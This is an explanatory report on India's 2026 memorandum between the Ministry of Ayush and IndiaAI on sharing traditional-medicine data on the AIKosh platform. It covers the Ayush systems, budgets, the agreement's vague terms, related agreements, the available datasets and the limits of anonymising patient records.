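# The 2026 agreement between India's Ministry of Ayush and IndiaAI

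## Ayush medicine and India's AI programme

On 31 July 2026, India's Ministry of Ayush, which is responsible for traditional medicine, and IndiaAI, which runs the government's artificial intelligence programme, announced a memorandum of understanding on AI research and innovation. The ministry is to share AI models and anonymised health data on a national platform, and Ayush institutions are to get access to subsidised computing. The memorandum runs for two years and commits neither side to spend money, according to ANI's *IndiaAI, Ayush Ministry Partner for AI in Traditional Healthcare* (2026). It covers research, capacity building, medicinal plants and drug administration, according to IANS's *AYUSH ministry partners with IndiaAI to accelerate innovation, research* (2026).

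### The Ayush systems

Ayush is an administrative name that began as an acronym of Ayurveda, Yoga and Naturopathy, Unani, Siddha and Homoeopathy. The government later added Sowa-Rigpa. Official publications such as the Press Information Bureau's *India's Traditional Medicine Systems* (2025) treat these systems as one sector, but they differ in their origins, their theories of illness and, for the most part, their treatments.

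Ayurveda is based on Sanskrit texts about two thousand years old. Its practitioners explain illness as an imbalance among three bodily principles, vata, pitta and kapha, and treat it with plant and mineral medicines, diet, oil massage and purging. They also judge each patient's prakriti, or constitutional type, so two people with the same complaint may be prescribed different treatments. Siddha developed in the Tamil-speaking south and has its own Tamil literature. It shares the three principles with Ayurveda but uses more metals and minerals.

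Unani medicine descends from Greek medicine, and its name means "Greek". Physicians writing in Arabic and Persian developed the Greek doctrine of four humours (blood, phlegm, yellow bile and black bile), and their successors brought it to India in the Middle Ages. Sowa-Rigpa, or Tibetan medicine, draws on Ayurveda and Chinese medicine. Its Indian practitioners work mainly in Himalayan regions such as Ladakh and Sikkim.

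Yoga, as a form of health care, consists of exercise, controlled breathing and meditation. Naturopathy came to India from the European "nature cure" movement of the nineteenth century, and its practitioners use fasting, diet, baths and mud packs instead of drugs. The physician Samuel Hahnemann devised homoeopathy in Germany in the 1790s on the principle that a substance which produces certain symptoms in a healthy person will cure them in a sick one. Homoeopaths dilute their remedies, often so far that no molecule of the starting substance is likely to remain.

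This matters for an agreement about data. A laboratory can test an Ayurvedic powder for plants, but a yoga class produces no sample to test. Proof that an Unani medicine works for one disease would not be evidence for homoeopathy, even though both would appear in the same ministry's records.

### Practitioners

Most Ayush doctors take a degree. The bachelor's course in Ayurveda or homoeopathy lasts five and a half years, including a year's internship. Graduates then register with a state council and may legally practise within the scope of their training, as the Ministry of Health and Family Welfare (2025) told Parliament. Two national regulators, both created by Acts of 2020, set standards for colleges, teachers and teaching hospitals. The National Commission for Indian System of Medicine covers Ayurveda, Siddha, Unani and Sowa-Rigpa, and the National Commission for Homoeopathy covers homoeopathy.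 Under the Act for Indian systems of medicine, the national commission recognises qualifications, and each state government had three years to set up a medical council with disciplinary powers, according to a summary by the legal publisher SCC Online. Neither commission covers yoga or naturopathy, so each state decides whether to register their practitioners.

The two most recent national counts of registered Ayush practitioners by system of medicine come from replies to Parliament. The Ministry of Ayush's *Registered Practitioners for AYUSH* (2024) gives figures for 2023. The news site Kashmir Life reported the other reply, from August 2026, in *Jammu Kashmir Has 5,564 Registered AYUSH Practitioners; Recruitment Responsibility Lies With UT*.

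| System | Practitioners, January 2023 | Practitioners, August 2026 reply | Colleges, April 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ayurveda | 355,416 | 350,174 | 541 |
| Homoeopathy | 330,407 | 364,729 | 270 |
| Unani | 51,969 | 48,242 | 58 |
| Siddha | 9,531 | 8,386 | 17 |
| Naturopathy | 4,379 | no figure | 49 (with yoga) |
| Sowa-Rigpa | 66 | 95 | 7 |
| Total | 751,768 | 771,626 | 942 |

Homoeopathy, which originated in Germany, is the largest Ayush profession by the newer count. The smaller systems are geographically concentrated. Tamil Nadu had 7,035 of the 9,531 Siddha practitioners in 2023, and Jammu and Kashmir had 63 of the 66 Sowa-Rigpa practitioners. Only eleven states and territories reported any naturopaths.

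These numbers are less reliable than they look, because state boards supply them and some boards report nothing. The registers show about 5,000 fewer Ayurveda practitioners than in 2023, although Ayush colleges of all kinds admit close to 60,000 undergraduates a year. A change in record-keeping seems a likelier explanation than a shrinking profession. India has 1,535,155 registered doctors of conventional medicine (which Indian officials call allopathy), about twice the Ayush total. The health minister adds the two groups together when calculating the number of people per doctor. NDTV reported that the minister was still using the 2023 figure for Ayush in July 2026.

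### The ministry and its budget

The government created the Ministry of Ayush in 2014 from a department of the health ministry. According to the Press Information Bureau, it regulates education, research, drug quality and the delivery of services. In 2024, the sector had 3,844 hospitals and 36,848 dispensaries, and Ayush practitioners also worked in ordinary public facilities, including 2,375 primary health centres and 306 district hospitals.

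The ministry runs little of this itself. Public health in India is a matter for the states, which hire the staff and carry out the National AYUSH Mission, the ministry's main scheme for upgrading clinics and hospitals. The ministry counted 37,804 dispensaries as of April 2023, of which 868 belonged to central government bodies. A promise by the ministry to share patient data therefore depends heavily on records created by people it does not employ. The ministry has more direct control over 12 national institutes, which teach and treat patients, and five research councils.

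Several of the Ministry of Ayush's bodies work in areas that the memorandum covers. The research councils run clinical studies, test drugs and document old texts. The National Medicinal Plants Board promotes the cultivation and conservation of the plants used to make the medicines. The Pharmacopoeia Commission publishes the official standards for Ayush drugs and acts as the appeal laboratory for disputed test results. The ministry supports training through Ayurgyan, a scheme that funds research projects and continuing education for practitioners.

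The ministry's budget for the financial year 2026–27 is ₹4,408.93 crore (about 44 billion rupees), according to the government magazine New India Samachar (2026). The health ministry's budget is ₹106,530.42 crore, about 24 times as much, according to the Press Information Bureau's *Prioritising Healthcare for a Viksit Bharat 2047* (2026).

The Ministry of Ayush's allocation in the 2026 budget was about 10 per cent higher than its original 2025–26 budget of ₹3,992.90 crore, given in the Ministry of Finance's *Notes on Demands for Grants, 2025-2026*. News reports presented the rise as 20 per cent. A PTI story carried by NewsDrum compared the new allocation with the revised 2025–26 estimate of ₹3,671.82 crore, made late in the year after the government had lowered its expectations of what the ministry would spend. The difference is larger for the National AYUSH Mission, whose ₹1,300 crore is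 two thirds more than its revised figure of ₹780.96 crore but only slightly more than its original budget of ₹1,275 crore. The 2026 budget also announced three new institutes like the All India Institute of Ayurveda while cutting the existing institute's allocation from ₹306.2 crore to ₹270.2 crore, as The Week's *Union Budget 2026* (2026) noted.

According to the detailed notes for 2025–26, the National AYUSH Mission received nearly a third of the total budget, and the research councils for Ayurveda, homoeopathy and Unani together received about a fifth, ₹836.7 crore. The medicinal plants scheme had ₹65 crore and the drug quality scheme ₹27 crore. There was no separate line for AI. The memorandum provides no funding, so cleaning, anonymising and describing records for release would have to be paid for from budgets like these.

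### The IndiaAI Mission

IndiaAI is a division of the Digital India Corporation, a not-for-profit company under the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY). According to Digital India, IndiaAI also has a memorandum with a public corporation in Uttar Pradesh, India's most populous state, to build up AI work there.

India's cabinet approved the IndiaAI Mission in March 2024 with ₹10,371.92 crore over five years. That averages a little over ₹2,000 crore a year, somewhat less than half of what the Ministry of Ayush now receives annually. The mission has seven parts: computing capacity, a platform for datasets, development of Indian AI models, applications for public problems, training, finance for startups, and work on safe and trustworthy AI. Its rationale is that most Indian researchers and small companies cannot afford computing power and good data on their own, so the state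 should buy or gather them once and let many people use them.

Two parts of the mission are directly relevant to the agreement with Ayush. AIKosh is the mission's online platform for sharing datasets, AI models and tools. The shared GPU service rents out the processors used to train and run most AI models, at a subsidised hourly price. It had more than 38,000 GPUs by February 2026.

Progress on the other parts was uneven as of February, judging by the Press Information Bureau's *Democratising AI in India* (2026). More than 500 teams had applied for help to build large AI models trained on Indian data and languages, and the mission had selected 12, including the company Sarvam AI and BharatGen, a project led by the Indian Institute of Technology Bombay. The mission had opened 31 data and AI laboratories in smaller cities, and state governments had proposed 174 technical colleges as sites for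 more. The plan provides fellowships for 500 doctoral students, 5,000 postgraduates and 8,000 undergraduates, but by July 2025 only a little over 200 students had received one.

AIKosh had grown quickly, to 7,541 datasets and 273 models in 20 sectors, but it was lightly used. By December 2025 the platform had 11,000 registered users and 26,000 downloads, or between three and four downloads per dataset. It is likely that a few datasets are popular and a great many have almost never been opened, and the Ayush material could end up in either group.

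By late 2026 the mission is just over halfway through its five years, and the Ayush ministry has begun to take part. On 19 September the ministry said its material was available on AIKosh, according to Prokerala's *Ayush Ministry exploring AI across healthcare, research, education, information services* (2026). The ministry is also taking part in the IndiaAI Innovation Challenge, a competition for applications. The uses it has in mind include health records that doctors can dictate, the detection of disease trends, and software to support personalised treatment. Its portals are available in 22 Indian languages through a separate arrangement with Bhashini, MeitY's translation service.

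### The ministry's digital systems and earlier AI work

Before the agreement, the ministry already had Ayush Grid, a programme of digital systems for care, research, education and drug regulation. One part of the Grid, the Ayush Hospital Management Information System (A-HMIS), holds patient records from Ayush hospitals and clinics. According to Kashmir Life, staff use it to register patients, enter diagnoses in a standard form, make referrals and file reports, and it connects to the Ayushman Bharat Digital Mission, the national programme for linking health records. A-HMIS is the obvious starting point for studying what happens to Ayush patients.

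AI itself had played a smaller part. *Integration of AI into Ayush* (2025), the Ministry of Ayush's answer to parliamentary question 2194 on 12 December 2025, lists the Ayush Grid platforms, a newly sanctioned centre at the Indian Institute of Technology Jodhpur to combine genomics, electronics and AI, and an agreement with the Birla Institute in Pilani. The agreement covers assessing how ready Ayush teachers and students are for AI and developing tools and courses for them. The ministry had also led the traditional medicine work in an international group on AI for health, and had helped prepare a module of the World Health Organization's disease classification, released in February 2025, that lets doctors record Ayurveda, Siddha and Unani diagnoses alongside conventional ones. The minister, Prataprao Jadhav, cited a WHO technical brief of July 2025 as recognition of India's work in the field,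 but named no AI model in use with patients and no trial of one.

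## What the memorandum says

Neither ministry appears to have published the memorandum. The available information about its terms comes from news reports of two official statements, one from each ministry. ANI's *IndiaAI, Ayush Ministry Partner for AI in Traditional Healthcare* is based on MeitY's statement. The IANS report is based on the Ayush ministry's, as is BioSpectrum India's *Ayush Ministry and IndiaAI sign MoU on harnessing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published a day later.

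The two versions agree on data sharing, but each includes details the other omits. Only ANI's account, which reports the announcement by the ministry that runs the computing subsidy, includes the two-year term, the renewal clause, the absence of any financial commitment and the word "anonymised". Only the version from the Ayush ministry, whose institutions will use the computers, includes the subsidised price of computing and the related service-level agreements. The subsidy and the absence of a financial commitment can both be true, since the subsidy presumably comes out of the IndiaAI Mission's existing budget.

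31 July is the date of the announcement; none of the accounts gives the day of signing. IANS had reported online by 11:30 that morning that the ministry "has signed", so the officials may have signed early that day or some days before.

Kavita Jain, a joint secretary, signed the memorandum for the Ministry of Ayush. Sudeep Srivastava, chief operating officer of the IndiaAI Mission and a joint secretary at MeitY, signed for IndiaAI. Joint secretaries are senior civil servants, two grades below the secretary who heads a ministry's staff.

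Srivastava's two posts leave some doubt about who the second party is. IndiaAI describes itself as an "independent business division" of the Digital India Corporation, and a division of a company does not normally have its own legal identity. The second party is therefore probably either the corporation or MeitY. Because no money is involved, the distinction would matter only if something went wrong, for example if shared records turned out to identify patients.

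### The terms

The Ministry of Ayush is to join AIKosh and share "eligible" anonymised health research artefacts there, which can be datasets, metadata (descriptions of what a dataset contains and how it was collected), AI models, toolkits or use cases. According to ANI, the material is meant to help researchers, startups and academic institutions build healthcare tools while following regulatory norms.

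Neither statement defines "eligible" or identifies who decides, so a cautious official could use the word to hold back almost anything. The phrase "health research" is also open to interpretation. Results from a research council's clinical study plainly qualify, but it is less clear that a clinic's prescription records do, because staff wrote them to treat people. Yet a researcher would need those routine records to see how Ayush doctors treat patients outside a study.

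The promise is easy to keep because very different things count as artefacts. A use case may be only a page describing a problem that AI might solve. The ministry would be sharing an artefact whether it uploaded that page or thousands of anonymised case histories, but only the case histories could help anyone study the effects of a treatment.

The Ayush ministry's version probably omits the word "anonymised" because it was shortened, and there is no sign that the two sides disagree about anonymisation. The condition applies only to data about people, so it doesn't cover photographs of medicinal plants or scanned manuscripts, though there may be other reasons not to release the manuscripts.

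**Computing.** In return, people and institutions in the Ayush sector can use IndiaAI's GPUs and other high-performance computers. IANS reported that they will pay subsidised rates, subject to "defined service-level agreements". Such agreements typically set out how much of the time a system must be running, how quickly staff must respond to a fault, and what happens if the provider doesn't meet these terms.

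Neither statement gives a price or an amount of computing time. It is also unclear who counts as part of the sector. Government research councils and teaching hospitals surely do, and drug manufacturers and software startups might too. Because the computing is subsidised rather than free, an Ayush college that wants to train a model still has to pay part of the cost.

Srivastava talked mainly about adding traditional healthcare datasets to AIKosh, and Jain about what AI could do for Ayush. Their remarks suggest an exchange of data for computing, though neither account makes one conditional on the other. An institution can apparently use the computers without sharing any records, and a hospital that takes months to prepare its records gets no extra computing time for it. The people who would have to prepare and share the records therefore have little reason to hurry.

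The Ayush ministry's statement lists four areas of focus: research, capacity building, medicinal plants and drug administration. "Capacity building" is the usual official term for training people and strengthening institutions. "Drug administration" almost certainly means regulating drugs here, rather than the usual medical sense of giving them to patients, because the ministry uses the same phrase for the part of Ayush Grid that deals with regulation.

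The four areas do not include patient care, which comes first in the ministry's description of Ayush Grid. The omission may mean little, since the ministry introduced the four areas with the word "including". Still, the memorandum has no explicit term about bringing AI into consulting rooms.

The memorandum runs for two years, with what ANI described as an automatic renewal clause "upon mutual consensus". That wording is ambiguous. It may mean that the memorandum continues unless either side objects, or that both sides must agree to renew it but can keep the same terms without signing again. The difference would matter if neither side acted before the two years ended, which is a real possibility because no budget depends on the memorandum.

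If the two years run from the signing, they end around July 2028. The IndiaAI Mission's five-year period ends in March 2029, about eight months later. A second two-year term would therefore outlast the mission's present funding, so subsidised computing would not be assured for the whole term.

Neither ministry takes on any financial commitment or liability. At the least, neither can bill the other for preparing data or providing support. It is less clear whether "liability" also covers harm from a faulty model or a leak of records. Even if it does, the clause binds only the two parties, so a patient whose records leaked would keep whatever rights the law already gave them.

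### What kind of agreement it is

A memorandum of understanding is weaker than a contract, which either side can enforce in court if the other fails to perform. The two bodies have used contracts elsewhere. IndiaAI's January 2026 innovation challenge, run with the Ayush ministry and the ministry for small businesses, offers a two-year work contract of up to ₹1 crore (10 million rupees). A company that won it and delivered nothing could expect to lose the money. Courts look at what the parties intended, so calling a document a memorandum does not by itself settle its legal force. But this memorandum is unlikely to reach court, because the parties are two arms of the same government and have ruled out financial liability.

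IndiaAI's work on cancer is an example of a funded scheme whose payments and results can be checked later. On 1 December 2026 it opened the second round of CATCH, a competition for AI tools in cancer care, with the National Cancer Grid, a network of cancer hospitals. Up to ten teams can each receive up to ₹50 lakh (5 million rupees) for pilot projects, according to Prokerala's *IndiaAI Mission launches CATCH 2.0 to spur AI-driven cancer care solutions* (2026). Up to seven successful teams may then qualify for grants of up to ₹1 crore to expand. The first round drew 299 applications and produced ten winners, whose tools are now in clinical validation.

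Unlike a regulation, the memorandum gives nobody the power to bind people who never agreed to it. The National Commission for Indian System of Medicine can set standards that every Ayurveda college has to meet, because Parliament gave it that power. The Ministry of Ayush cannot use the memorandum to make a state government's hospital release records or to make a drug manufacturer hand over test results. The memorandum also leaves the law on patient data unchanged.

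The two sides have not announced a detailed plan. The published accounts do not include a target number of datasets, the names of any datasets, a timetable beyond the two years, a procedure for ethical review, or a commitment to publish progress reports. Some of this may be in the full text, or officials may work it out later. For now, even one dataset on AIKosh would satisfy the published terms, and an outsider in 2028 would have no agreed measure for judging the memorandum a failure.

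### The agreements with ICMR and BHASHINI

Two agreements from May 2026 help show which of these gaps are usual. One is between IndiaAI and the Indian Council of Medical Research (ICMR), the government's main body for biomedical research. The other is between the Ministry of Ayush and the Digital India BHASHINI Division, MeitY's translation service.

| | IndiaAI and ICMR | Ayush ministry and BHASHINI | IndiaAI and Ayush ministry |
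|---|---|---|---|
| Announced | 7 May 2026 | 14 May 2026 | 31 July 2026 |
| Data or other material | Research datasets, models and toolkits for AIKosh | Ayush terminology and language datasets | Datasets, metadata, models, toolkits and use cases for AIKosh |
| Stated condition on sharing | Anonymised and ethics-approved | None reported | "Eligible" and anonymised |
| Computing | Subsidised | None reported | Subsidised |
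| Specific joint work | AI tools for public health problems | Translation across Ayush portals, apps and AI tools | None reported |

The ICMR memorandum looks like the model for the Ayush one. TelecomTalk (2026) described the ICMR memorandum's computing terms in almost the same words that the Ayush ministry later used, including the "critical infrastructure requirements" that the GPUs are to meet. IndiaAI may well have a standard text that it adapts for each partner. If so, the differences between the two memorandums deserve more attention.

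One difference is that ICMR's datasets are to be "ethics-approved" as well as anonymised. A committee grants ethics approval and may ask whether patients consented to research, who will use the data and what harm could follow. A hospital could remove every name from its records without such a review. The Manufacturing Frontier's *IndiaAI and ICMR Sign MoU to Accelerate Responsible AI Adoption in Healthcare* also quoted an assurance about ethical standards, data privacy and regulatory frameworks. The closest equivalents in the Ayush accounts are references to regulatory norms and "responsible" development.

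Ayush data may be reviewed before release. The word "eligible" may refer to a process that includes an ethics committee, and studies by the ministry's research councils may already have had approval when they began. Review is more doubtful for routine clinic records, because nobody collected them for a study.

ICMR also had more ready to contribute. It is providing datasets, models and toolkits developed under an existing framework called MIDAS (Medical Information Data for AI Solutions), so IndiaAI knew roughly what it would receive. The Ayush accounts identify no such collection. In them, Naman Goyal, an official who works on Ayush Grid, says the Grid is developing AI platforms under a component called Emerging Technologies. This suggests that Ayush Grid will do the work, but it is unclear which data it will release.

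Besides exchanging data and computing, the partners in the ICMR agreement will develop AI tools together, according to TelecomTalk. They will draw on ICMR's figures for disease burden, meaning how much illness and death each disease causes. The partners can use those figures to prioritize a disease that kills many people over one that is merely easy to model. The Ayush memorandum names four broad areas but no comparable method for choosing among projects within them.

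The agreement with BHASHINI is narrower and easier to check. It aims to transcribe and translate Ayush material and to build the translation service into the ministry's portals, apps and AI tools. Lokmat Times' *Ayush Ministry signs MoU with BHASHINI for multilingual translation* (2026) reported a plan to offer several of these in all 22 languages listed in the Eighth Schedule of India's constitution. Subodh Kumar, a director in the ministry, signed the agreement with Amitabh Nag, BHASHINI's chief executive. The ministry's secretary, Rajesh Kotecha, attended. Medical Dialogues' *AYUSH Ministry inks MoU with BHASHINI to enhance multilingual digital healthcare services* reported that Kavita Jain also attended. About ten weeks later, Jain signed the IndiaAI agreement for the ministry.

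The BHASHINI agreement also provides for specialised vocabularies and language datasets covering all the Ayush systems. Terms from these systems are harder to translate than everyday language. The Ayurvedic terms vata and kapha, for example, literally mean something like "wind" and "phlegm", and a general translation program that used those words would mislead a reader about a diagnosis. If the ministry builds these datasets well, they would be good candidates for AIKosh. They would also raise fewer privacy problems than patient records if they came from textbooks and official documents.

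### What happened after July

The ministry reported progress on both agreements on 19 September 2026, seven weeks after the IndiaAI announcement. It said that its artefacts were now on AIKosh and that its Ayush Grid portals were available in the 22 languages. The IANS report of the statement has no titles or numbers for the artefacts. Seven weeks is a short time to select, anonymise and review patient records, so the ministry probably began with material that was already fit to publish.

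The ministry was vaguer about computing. It said that working with IndiaAI and BHASHINI created "opportunities to explore" advanced computing, among other things, but did not report that any Ayush institution had used IndiaAI's GPUs.

Most of the statement was about chatbots on Ayush Grid, several of which fall within the memorandum's areas. One, a research assistant, helps users navigate the literature on the Ayush Research Portal. Another serves Ayush colleges and their students, and a third, e-CHARAK, assists with the trade in medicinal plants. Others answer the public's questions about Ayush, recommend yoga and advise investors. None of those listed deals with drug regulation. The ministry presented the chatbots as part of the Grid's own growth, and the memorandum probably had little to do with them, because a chatbot of this kind usually takes more than seven weeks to plan, build and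 release.

The memorandum's list of areas does not include patient care. The uses of AI that the ministry is pursuing through the IndiaAI Innovation Challenge, such as health records that doctors can dictate, all concern patient care. The ministry's most ambitious clinical projects are therefore going through this competition, which began before the memorandum and offers contracts.

In late October the ministry launched another competition, a National Innovation Challenge to encourage the use of AI in Ayurveda, as BioSpectrum India's *Ayush Ministry launches National Innovation Challenge* reported. The challenge is narrower than the memorandum, which covers the whole Ayush sector. The September statement also emphasised Ayurveda. It presented AI as the next frontier for "Ayurveda and the wider Ayush sector", and yoga was the only other system named in the IANS report.

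## Patient records and traditional knowledge as shared data

The ministry could share patient records, an index of research or old medical texts on AIKosh, but each poses a problem. Patient records can expose people's illnesses. An index of research is safe to publish but gives scientists little data to reanalyse. The recipes in old texts don't identify patients, but a company could profit from them while the people who preserved them get nothing.

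### Patient records

A-HMIS is potentially the richest source. *Ayush Ministry launches digital tools to strengthen healthcare services* (Rajput, 2026) reports that doctors and pharmacists use it to keep patient records and track medicine stocks. Stock records need not name patients, so the ministry could release them with little risk to privacy.

It is hard to judge how complete the patient records are. The available descriptions of A-HMIS list its functions but not how many patients are in it, what share of clinics use it daily, or how often doctors note whether a patient recovered. A record that omits recovery shows what a doctor prescribed but little about whether it helped.

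The ministry has published more about NAMASTE, the National Ayush Morbidity and Standardized Terminologies Electronic portal, which collects counts of diagnoses. According to the Ministry of Ayush's *NAMASTE Portal* (2024), a reply to Parliament, 218 hospitals, dispensaries and practitioners had registered since October 2017, and 175 of them were uploading data every month. India had more than 40,000 Ayush hospitals and dispensaries in 2024, so the number uploading monthly was equivalent to fewer than one in 200. The units are also unrepresentative, as 66 of the 105 entries for Ayurveda are in Delhi. Three clinics appear twice among those 105 entries.

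The state and territory figures add up to about 16 million outpatient encounters. Each encounter is probably one visit, so someone who came six times would be counted six times. Five states, including Haryana and Jharkhand, have no figures.

Some of the totals are wrong. The printed national total for homoeopathy, 2,265,540, leaves out five states, and the correct sum is 3,225,599. None of the outpatient totals for the union territories matches the rows above it. Siddha and Unani have the same printed total there, 655,740, although their rows add up to 573,817 and 919,544. Whoever prepared the reply may have introduced these errors, and the underlying database may be sound. But a developer who downloaded a table like this could easily train a model on the mistakes.

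The portal has been cheap to build and run, costing the ministry about ₹99 lakh (9.9 million rupees) up to 2024–25. The ministry set aside another ₹75 lakh for publicity and training. Of that, the institute in charge spent ₹94,223 and passed ₹42 lakh to other institutes for meetings, which leaves about ₹32 lakh unexplained. The pandemic may have prevented some of the training, but accurate coding depends on that training.

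### Codes for diagnoses

NAMASTE is also a vocabulary of standard terms and codes for diagnoses in Ayurveda, Siddha and Unani, so that a computer can recognise the same diagnosis when two doctors spell it differently or use different names for it.

The international counterpart is the traditional medicine module that the ministry helped prepare for ICD-11, the World Health Organization's classification of diseases. It is the second module in its chapter, after one covering diagnoses from ancient Chinese medicine that are also used in Japan and Korea. An Ayurvedic doctor who sees a patient with swollen, stiff joints can use both kinds of code, recording *amavata* together with rheumatoid arthritis. Researchers could then check how often the two diagnoses occur together, and whether doctors in Kerala use *amavata* for the same patients as doctors in Delhi. Journals of India's *What is A-HMIS?*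 lists dual coding among the system's built-in standards, though doctors may still leave one of the codes blank.

The module has no diagnoses specific to homoeopathy. Homoeopaths can use conventional disease codes, but these leave out the detailed symptoms that homoeopaths use to choose a remedy.

Shared codes let researchers count diagnoses but do not show that a diagnosis is valid. If 10,000 records carry a code for a kapha disorder, doctors made that diagnosis 10,000 times, but the patients may have had nothing else in common. To test the diagnosis, researchers would need to have two doctors examine the same patients separately, compare their conclusions, and then check whether the diagnosis predicted anything, such as how the illness developed. WHO cautions that including traditional medicine in the classification does not endorse its scientific validity. The Ministry of Ayush overstated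 what the codes can do when it listed the module among its steps towards "scientific validation".

### Research records

The ministry's research records are mainly indexes. Hello Mentor's *ayush digital initiatives for integrative medicine* dates the Ayush Research Portal, which indexes research findings, to 2011. DHARA, an index of Ayurveda articles, began in 2010, and a homoeopathy index followed in 2016. An index helps readers find a study, but the journal or authors may own the article, and the researchers usually keep each participant's measurements. The ministry could therefore list thousands of papers on AIKosh without sharing the data behind them.

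Trial registrations are different because researchers write them before they know the results. A registration normally states which treatments a trial will compare, how many people it will enrol and what it will measure. Comparing registrations with published papers can reveal trials whose results never appeared or whose main measure changed after registration. In 2021 the ministry launched a portal for the Ayurveda entries in India's national trials registry (e-Granthalaya, *Ayush ministry launches 5 key data portals, 4 publications on Ayurveda*, 2021). These entries involve little privacy risk and would make a useful dataset, but a model trained on them would learn what researchers planned to test rather than what they found.

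One large dataset on Ayush is already available outside AIKosh. NSSO's *AYUSH of NSS 79th round* (2024), from the government's household survey of 2022–23, has records for 752,477 people in 181,298 households. The statistics ministry distributes it through its online library, where users have downloaded files 4,255 times. Unlike clinic records, the survey covers households in general, including people who never visit an Ayush clinic.

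### Texts and manuscripts

The ministry's texts range from modern formularies, which give a medicine's ingredients and proportions, to palm-leaf manuscripts. The National Institute of Indian Medical Heritage in Hyderabad has a library of 18,691 books as well as medical manuscripts, according to *Literary Research*, a page by CCRAS, the government's research council for Ayurveda. ThePrint reported that the institute also keeps more than 800 historical objects, some a thousand years old.

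ThePrint also reported that the central government's Gyan Bharatam Mission, which has ₹482.85 crore for 2024 to 2031, had digitised more than 7.5 lakh (750,000) manuscripts. They cover every subject, and scholars have never studied many of them. Because the scans are only images, someone has to transcribe them before a language model can be trained on the text. The script is often one that few people read, so an error in copying a dose may go unnoticed.

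A finished collection can be small compared with these totals. The Indian Institute of Technology Bombay put 30 ancient textbooks on medicine, astronomy, mathematics and other subjects on AIKosh. They contain about 218,000 sentences and 1.5 million words, according to Digital Watch's *IIT Bombay and BharatGen lead AI push with cultural datasets*. That is tiny by the standards of language-model training, but computers can search the text.

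### How AIKosh works

AIKosh opened on 6 March 2025. Anyone can browse its dataset descriptions, but downloading requires registration through a government sign-in service. AIKosh's *User Manual* lists three roles for registered users: explorers search and download, contributors upload material for an organisation, and the organisation's administrators approve what it publishes. If the ministry follows this procedure, its staff will have a large say in which records are "eligible", a word the memorandum's published terms do not define.

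Each artefact has one of three settings, as Vikaspedia, a government-backed online encyclopedia, explains:

- **Open:** every registered user can find and download it.
- **Restricted:** users can find it but need the contributor's approval to download it.
- **Private:** only the contributor can download it.

The restricted setting suits sensitive records best, but it controls only who gets a copy. Once a researcher has downloaded the file, its safety depends on that person and on any conditions the ministry attached.

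In a reply to Parliament, MeitY's *Monetisation of Non-Personal Data* (2025), the minister said AIKosh was meant to provide access to non-personal data and ruled out selling the data. A-HMIS records would therefore have to be made non-personal before they could go on AIKosh, even under the restricted setting. Data owners decide the terms of access under a 2012 government policy.

By 2 August 2026 the platform had 13,970 datasets, nearly double the 7,541 it had in February. It also had 329 models and 26,951 registered users, who had made 55,706 downloads, according to Sachdeva's *Accessing AI Data*. Part of the growth comes from importing tables from older government sites. Each quarter's attendance at Ayush clinics can be a separate dataset, so the number of datasets is a poor measure of how much material there is.

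Sachdeva, an intern at the think tank IMPRI, argued that such fast growth raised doubts about quality and proposed a team of specialists to verify data. AIKosh gives datasets an "AI Readiness Score" to help users judge how usable they are. Such a score can measure how well a dataset is formatted and described, but not whether doctors entered the right diagnoses.

IndiaAI held a workshop on AIKosh on 20 August. News On AIR's *IndiaAI Mission organises workshop on AIKosh to strengthen India's AI-ready data ecosystem* (2026) reported general remarks about the value of data and its responsible use. SuperKalam's *IndiaAI Mission Organises Workshop on AIKosh to Strengthen India's AI-Ready Data Ecosystem* (2026), a summary for exam candidates, reported more specifically that Saurabh Garg, who heads the statistics ministry's staff, wanted data to be discoverable, understandable and interoperable,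 meaning that different systems can exchange it. Data can have all three qualities and still be inaccurate, and neither account mentions a minimum standard of accuracy.

### Ayush material on AIKosh

Several Ayush artefacts on AIKosh come from organisations other than the ministry.

| Artefact | Contents | Licence | Downloads |
|---|---|---|---|
| BhashaBench-Ayur | 14,963 exam questions on Ayurveda | Creative Commons Attribution | 64 |
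| AyurParam | A language model trained further on Ayurveda material | Creative Commons Attribution | 20 |
| Outpatient attendance, January–March 2019 | Attendance figures, 16.60 KB | Government open data licence | 3 |
| Outpatient attendance, first quarter of 2017 | Attendance figures | Not shown | 23 |

The consortium BharatGen contributed a set of exam questions, *BhashaBench-Ayur*, and a model, AyurParam. *BhashaBench-Ayur* is for testing AI models and draws on more than 50 exams, in English and Hindi. BharatGen describes AyurParam as able to interpret classical texts and give clinical guidance. Both have a Creative Commons licence that lets anyone reuse and redistribute them, even commercially, if they credit the source.

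The attendance tables come from the government's general open data site. AIKosh's *Quarterly Range-wise Performance of Public Facilities for Ayush* attributes the 2019 figures to HMIS, which is probably the health ministry's reporting system for public facilities and is separate from A-HMIS. The tables can show how busy clinics were, but not which illnesses patients had or which medicines they received.

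IndiaAI's *AI-driven Decision Support for Ayurveda*, a use case also on AIKosh, describes a proposed system that would search classical texts, research papers and clinical records for relevant passages, then use a language model to write treatment advice from them. The entry is two paragraphs long and refers readers to two pages of a casebook.

None of these artefacts contains a patient record. The ministry may have added others, but the rest of Indian medicine already shares far more patient data. The health technology company Eka Care has put more than 6.8 million anonymised laboratory readings from 100,000 people on AIKosh, according to its *Empowering Indian Healthcare AI with High-Quality Data*. People do use AIKosh when it has data they want. They had downloaded Eka Care's dataset 282 times and one from the Indian Council of Medical Research 2,709 times.

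### What makes a record anonymous

Removing names is the easiest step in anonymising patient records, and often the least effective. In the 1990s, the computer scientist Latanya Sweeney identified the Massachusetts governor's hospital records in a dataset without names by matching his postcode, birth date and sex against a voter list.

Hospitals can also replace each name with a code, such as "patient 4071", so that a researcher can follow one person through several visits. But somebody usually keeps the key that links codes to names, and the details of the visits may reveal who the patient is. Anonymisation is stricter, requiring that nobody could reasonably identify a person from the record, even by combining it with other information.

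Suppose a clinic releases records that identify each of 1,000 patients only by sex, one of eight age bands and one of 50 diagnoses. That allows 2 × 8 × 50 = 800 combinations. If patients were spread across them at random, about 287 would have a combination that no other patient shared. A neighbour who knew that a woman in her forties went to the clinic for psoriasis might find her row and see what else it contained, such as her medicines or a second illness.

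Releasing data for a whole district makes individual patients harder to identify. With 40,000 patients in the data, the average rises to 50 patients per combination of details, so the neighbour could no longer tell which row was hers from those details alone.

However, the average is misleading for rare diagnoses. If a disease affects one patient in 10,000, the district has about four patients with it, who could fall into any of 16 combinations of sex and age. Each has roughly an 82 per cent chance of being the only one in their combination. The hospital could group rare diseases as "other" or leave those patients out, but then nobody could use the data to study those diseases.

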